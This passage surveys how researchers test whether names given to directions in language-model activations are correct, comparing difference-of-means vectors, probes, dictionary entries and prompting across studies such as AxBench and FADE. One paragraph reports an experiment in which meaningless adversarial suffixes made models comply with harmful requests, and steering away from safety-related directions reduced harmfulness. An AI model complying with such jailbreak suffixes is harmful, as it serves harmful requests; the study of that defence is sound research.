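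A small copy of Steerling had the weakest average effect, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers injected vectors into its early layers, while they edited the other models' scores directly. The copy responded well in a separate test on groups of related concepts. Suppressing a group made its tokens almost disappear, and injecting it raised their probability to about the level in the plain bottleneck.

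The designs therefore promise different things to someone who edits a named score:

| Design | What is guaranteed | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without a residual | The answer changes only through the edited score | That a correct edit improves the answer, if scores leak |
| Unconstrained residual | Nothing about the full model's response | That the concepts have much influence at all |
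| Steerling-8B | An exact change in each token's score at the last step, if the other parts stay fixed | The effect of injecting a concept into earlier layers |
| Isolated residual | The residual has not altered what the concept part learned | That the full model responds as the concept part does, which training only encourages |

In Steerling-8B, raising $k_i$ by 0.1 changes the score of token $y$ by exactly $0.1\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$, provided that $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ stay fixed. If the software instead recalculates the residual $\varepsilon$ as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, the residual cancels the edit and the output doesn't change.

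## What a name on an axis claims and how to test it

Steerling-8B's exact arithmetic is no evidence that its names are right. Calling an axis "sentiment" makes four claims, and each can fail while others hold:

- **Tracking.** The coordinate rises with sentiment on inputs that nobody used to find or name the axis.
- **Specificity.** The coordinate responds to little else.
- **Control.** Moving an activation vector along the axis changes the sentiment of the output and little else.
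- **Agreement.** People who didn't choose the name would choose it too.

Tracking and specificity define what it means for a sentiment direction to exist, and control is evidence that the model uses it. None of the four is evidence about coverage, since an axis can be correctly named even if no other axis in the space has a name.

### A measure for each claim

A common measure of tracking is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random text with the quality gets a higher value than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect axis gives 1. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, rescale it to

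$$|2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$$

so that guessing scores 0. They compute this once on ordinary text and once on text that a language model writes from the name alone. The two can disagree. In one of their examples the label was "belt", but the activations followed the phrase "under someone's belt". Ordinary texts with high values fitted the label well enough, while newly written texts about belts failed to produce high values.

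AUROC is a weak test of specificity when a concept is rare. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the texts with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If half of all texts have the concept, 90% of the flagged texts are correct, but if only one in a hundred has it, about 8% are. Puri and colleagues therefore use *average precision*, which ranks texts from the highest value to the lowest, calculates the share of fitting texts so far at each text that fits the name, and averages those shares. If the order is fitting, unrelated, fitting, and no other text fits, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. The label "each" scored lower on this measure because many unrelated words produced strong activations too.

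To measure control, Puri and colleagues change the coordinate by several amounts and let the model continue a text. If $R$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at the best setting, and $R_0$ is the share with the coordinate at zero, the score is

$$\frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

or 0 if this is negative. A rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. The measure ignores damage, so a model that just repeated "happy" could get full marks for happiness. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have a language model give each output 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and take the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Even this doesn't fully test "little else". If raising sentiment also made the text more formal, the score could stay the same.

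To test whether people agree with an axis's name, researchers can show them the inputs or words that score highest on it and ask them to choose between the name and close alternatives, without saying which is official. The Steerling label study used a similar test. The word-intrusion test is weaker because it checks only whether an axis's top words belong together.

A name can control a model's behavior even when people wouldn't agree that it fits. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught the language model Gemma-3-4B a new word that made it answer in a single sentence, then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Yet hardly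 anyone would choose "lack" as a name for brevity.

### Finding a direction for a chosen word

The simplest method is the *difference of means*. Researchers collect activation vectors for texts that have the quality and for texts that don't, average each group, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h_j^{-}$$

The alternative is to train a linear probe on the same labelled texts. The two methods can give quite different directions. Take a layer whose first unit computes size plus danger and whose second computes danger alone:

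$$h = (\text{size} + \text{danger},\ \text{danger})$$

If the large and small animals in the sample are equally dangerous on average, their means differ only in the first unit, and the difference of means points along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises size by 1 and leaves danger unchanged, so it is the right vector for controlling size. But its dot product with $h$ is size plus danger, so a small, dangerous animal looks large. A probe would learn (1, −1), whose dot product with $h$ is exactly size. Adding (1, −1), however, raises size by 2 and lowers danger by 1.

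The difference of means also depends heavily on the sample. If the large animals in the sample are 2 units larger and 1 unit more dangerous than the small ones, the difference points along (3, 1), which mixes the two qualities. The contrasting texts should therefore match in everything except the quality of interest.

With word vectors, a pair of opposite words can replace the texts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) subtracted each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, then averaged the nine differences to get a direction for size. The dot product of an animal's word vector with this direction is the animal's predicted size.

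They compared the predictions with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a quality, such as animals by size or sports by danger, with 25 raters for each. The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations exceeded 0.5. The correlation was highest for first names by gender, at 0.94, and was −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement between raters explains little of the mismatch between predictions and ratings, since averages from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.94. Both ends of the scale matter, because projecting onto one end alone gave a median correlation of 0.06.

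The choice of words affects the direction considerably. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the cosine between one of the nine differences and the average of the other eight was 0.53 on average, an angle of about 58 degrees. Some of this similarity is automatic, because the nine differences reuse the same six words. Six unrelated word vectors of equal length would give a cosine of 0.43. A single pair of opposites is therefore an unreliable way to define size, and averaging over several pairs is sensible.

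These results were an early sign that word vectors contain information about how much of a named quality something has. They test whether a direction tracks the quality it is named for, but not whether it measures only that quality. A "size" direction that partly measured danger could still correlate well with the size of animals, since large animals are often dangerous.

### Chosen directions against dictionary entries

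AxBench compares directions that people choose with the entries of learned dictionaries. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from existing labels for sparse autoencoder entries. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that express it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as 72 counterexamples. The detection test also included hard cases that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a financial bank for a concept about rivers.

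For the control test, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions and added each direction at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored the other half. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Control (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
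| Asking a language model (detection) or prompting (control) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but its control score is less than half as high, so two directions can track a concept equally well and differ greatly in how well they control it. The example with (1, −1) shows the same pattern, but it may explain only part of the gap because real layers are far more complicated.

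Much of the dictionaries' poor detection comes from their labels. Choosing the entry that best separated the training texts, regardless of its label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Control didn't improve, so an entry that detects a concept well isn't necessarily the one that produces it. A method that uses only word counts, and nothing from inside the model, scores 0.914 on detection. Most of these concepts can therefore be recognised from vocabulary alone, and a score of 0.94 isn't strong evidence of an abstract representation.

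Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels make dictionaries much better at control too. They relabelled entries using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with its topics. An entry gets the tag "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each entry. On several forums, the entries scored about the same as the AxBench average for LoRA, a light form of retraining (0.615), but prompting still did better.

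This is a fair correction, but it doesn't reverse AxBench's ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the entries that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Their tags are also simpler than the old labels, and prompting improved with them too. The LoRA score comes from the old, harder concepts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The selected entries did better than random ones even with their old labels, which suggests that selection accounts for some of the gain.

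### Directions from written stories

Difference-of-means vectors need matched texts, which used to limit the method to a few concepts at a time. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write the texts. The researchers listed 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as honest admission of limits and overclaiming, and defined each pair in a sentence or two. The models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. Contrasting stories share a setup, which helps keep other qualities equal. The stories, about two million in all, cost roughly $500.

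On one view, a direction belongs to a pair of opposing concepts, because contrasting one concept with different opposites gives different directions. "Honesty" would then be an incomplete name for an axis until someone specifies the other end.

They also measured how many stories it takes to find a direction. With eight stories per side, a vector separated unseen stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. Yet two vectors from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine at least 0.91, and vectors from two separate halves of the full set had a cosine of 0.99. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a direction is stable, because many directions can separate the same texts.

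The vectors still worked on languages, genres and writers that the researchers had left out, with median AUROCs of at least 0.993. To test them on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages, took up to 128 top candidates for each end of each pair, and had a language model check them. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and about 90% had at least 64. This is good evidence that the vectors detect their concepts outside the stories, but weaker evidence that they respond only to those concepts. A pair with 64 confirmed examples could have at least as many false ones, and the counts don't measure how many real examples the vectors missed.

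The vectors' control scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 in three models, at the best layer and strength for each. These scores are much higher than the 0.239 in AxBench, but the tests differ. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts on the theme of each pair, such as a post about social mobility for hardiness and helplessness. In AxBench, the concept has to appear in answers to general instructions, where it may not fit naturally. Scherbakov and colleagues didn't test dictionary entries on their own prompts, so their results can't show which kind of direction is better.

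One of their experiments shows why a test of control needs random directions for comparison. They attacked models with meaningless suffixes that make them comply with harmful requests, then pushed the activations away from the safety-related directions that the suffixes had shifted. For Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength lowered it to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction did not require safety-related directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random ones lowered it only to 0.332.

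### Names that look right and are not

Researchers usually name an axis by reading the inputs with the highest values on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for coordinates in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. On questions from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were statements that began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. A name based on any one of these collections would have been clear but wrong. Across four collections, the coordinates studied had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Repeating the search on several kinds of text tests whether a name holds beyond one collection.

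They also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for native coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The samples were small, with between 25 and 33 sets of each kind, but the results show that random sentences are too weak a control here. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to lie close together, and BERT places similar sentences near one another, so almost any direction gets a plausible name. Testing random directions in the same way reveals this problem, and de Varda and colleagues applied the same principle when they rotated whole sets of axes.

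Even on a single collection of texts, top examples leave out an axis's weaker responses, and automatic scores can hide this problem. In one popular method, a language model predicts an axis's activations from its label, and the score is how well the predictions correlate with the real values. Puri and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a sample from Llama 3.1 8B whose labels scored best by this method. Compared with the average label, those labels tracked their neurons only slightly better and had worse specificity. Rating examples from the whole range of activation, including inputs the labeller never saw, controls for this problem.

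Some names are accurate but give no information about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the highlighted words in a text had activated the entry. In the largest model, it did about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. Its accuracy was close to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the test does detect a complete lack of structure. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer.

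An entry for a particular word in a random network does track that word, because random weights preserve a recognisable trace of the word's vector. The label is accurate, but it describes the input rather than anything produced by training. Running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the network shows how much of a score arises without training. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity is spread over different tokens. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained networks this spread grew with depth, while entries from the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference that the label scores did not reflect.

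### Concepts that have no word

All these tests start from a name that someone already has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words won't be enough. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, so some of a model's concepts have no human counterpart, and others turn out to differ from the human concepts they resemble. Long descriptions are too clumsy to use in every conversation, so they argue that people need new words, both for models' concepts and for human concepts that people want models to learn.

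Hewitt and colleagues' best example of a missing word comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that strong players didn't already have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Another example is a unit that OpenAI found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because it correlated with the sentiment of reviews. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. The subscript is worth using for any axis that has passed only a test of tracking.

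One reply is that a phrase can be a name. People manage without a single word for "the day after tomorrow", and most dictionary labels are already phrases. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, and object only that it may be long and hard to combine with other words. For example, people could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse" if "house" took a paragraph to express.

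The neologism experiments provide some evidence on this point. The researchers added new words to Gemma's vocabulary for seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and trained only the new words' vectors. On average, using a new word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it. The descriptions worked nearly as well, moving the answers 83% of the way, compared with 25% for the first single-word synonym the model offered.

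The average obscures one clear failure of the description, which achieved 32% for the habit of using the word "like" very often, while the new word achieved 103%. More importantly, people had chosen all seven concepts and could already describe them, so the experiment can't show whether a description would work for a concept that nobody has, which is the case the argument depends on. The chess study comes closer, but it shows only that experts can learn unfamiliar concepts, not that they need a word to do so.

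One weakness of this reply is that a description with enough clauses can fit almost any axis, including a random one. Puri and colleagues allow a label to list several unrelated topics if the axis responds to all of them, so "password crackers or the fourth Gospel" could pass their tests of tracking and specificity without naming one quality that the topics share. A phrase is a useful name only if it is much shorter than a list of the inputs it covers and people can apply it to inputs they haven't seen. A new word must also meet the second condition, so whoever coins one must give other people enough examples to learn it, then check that their judgments of new inputs match each other and the axis.
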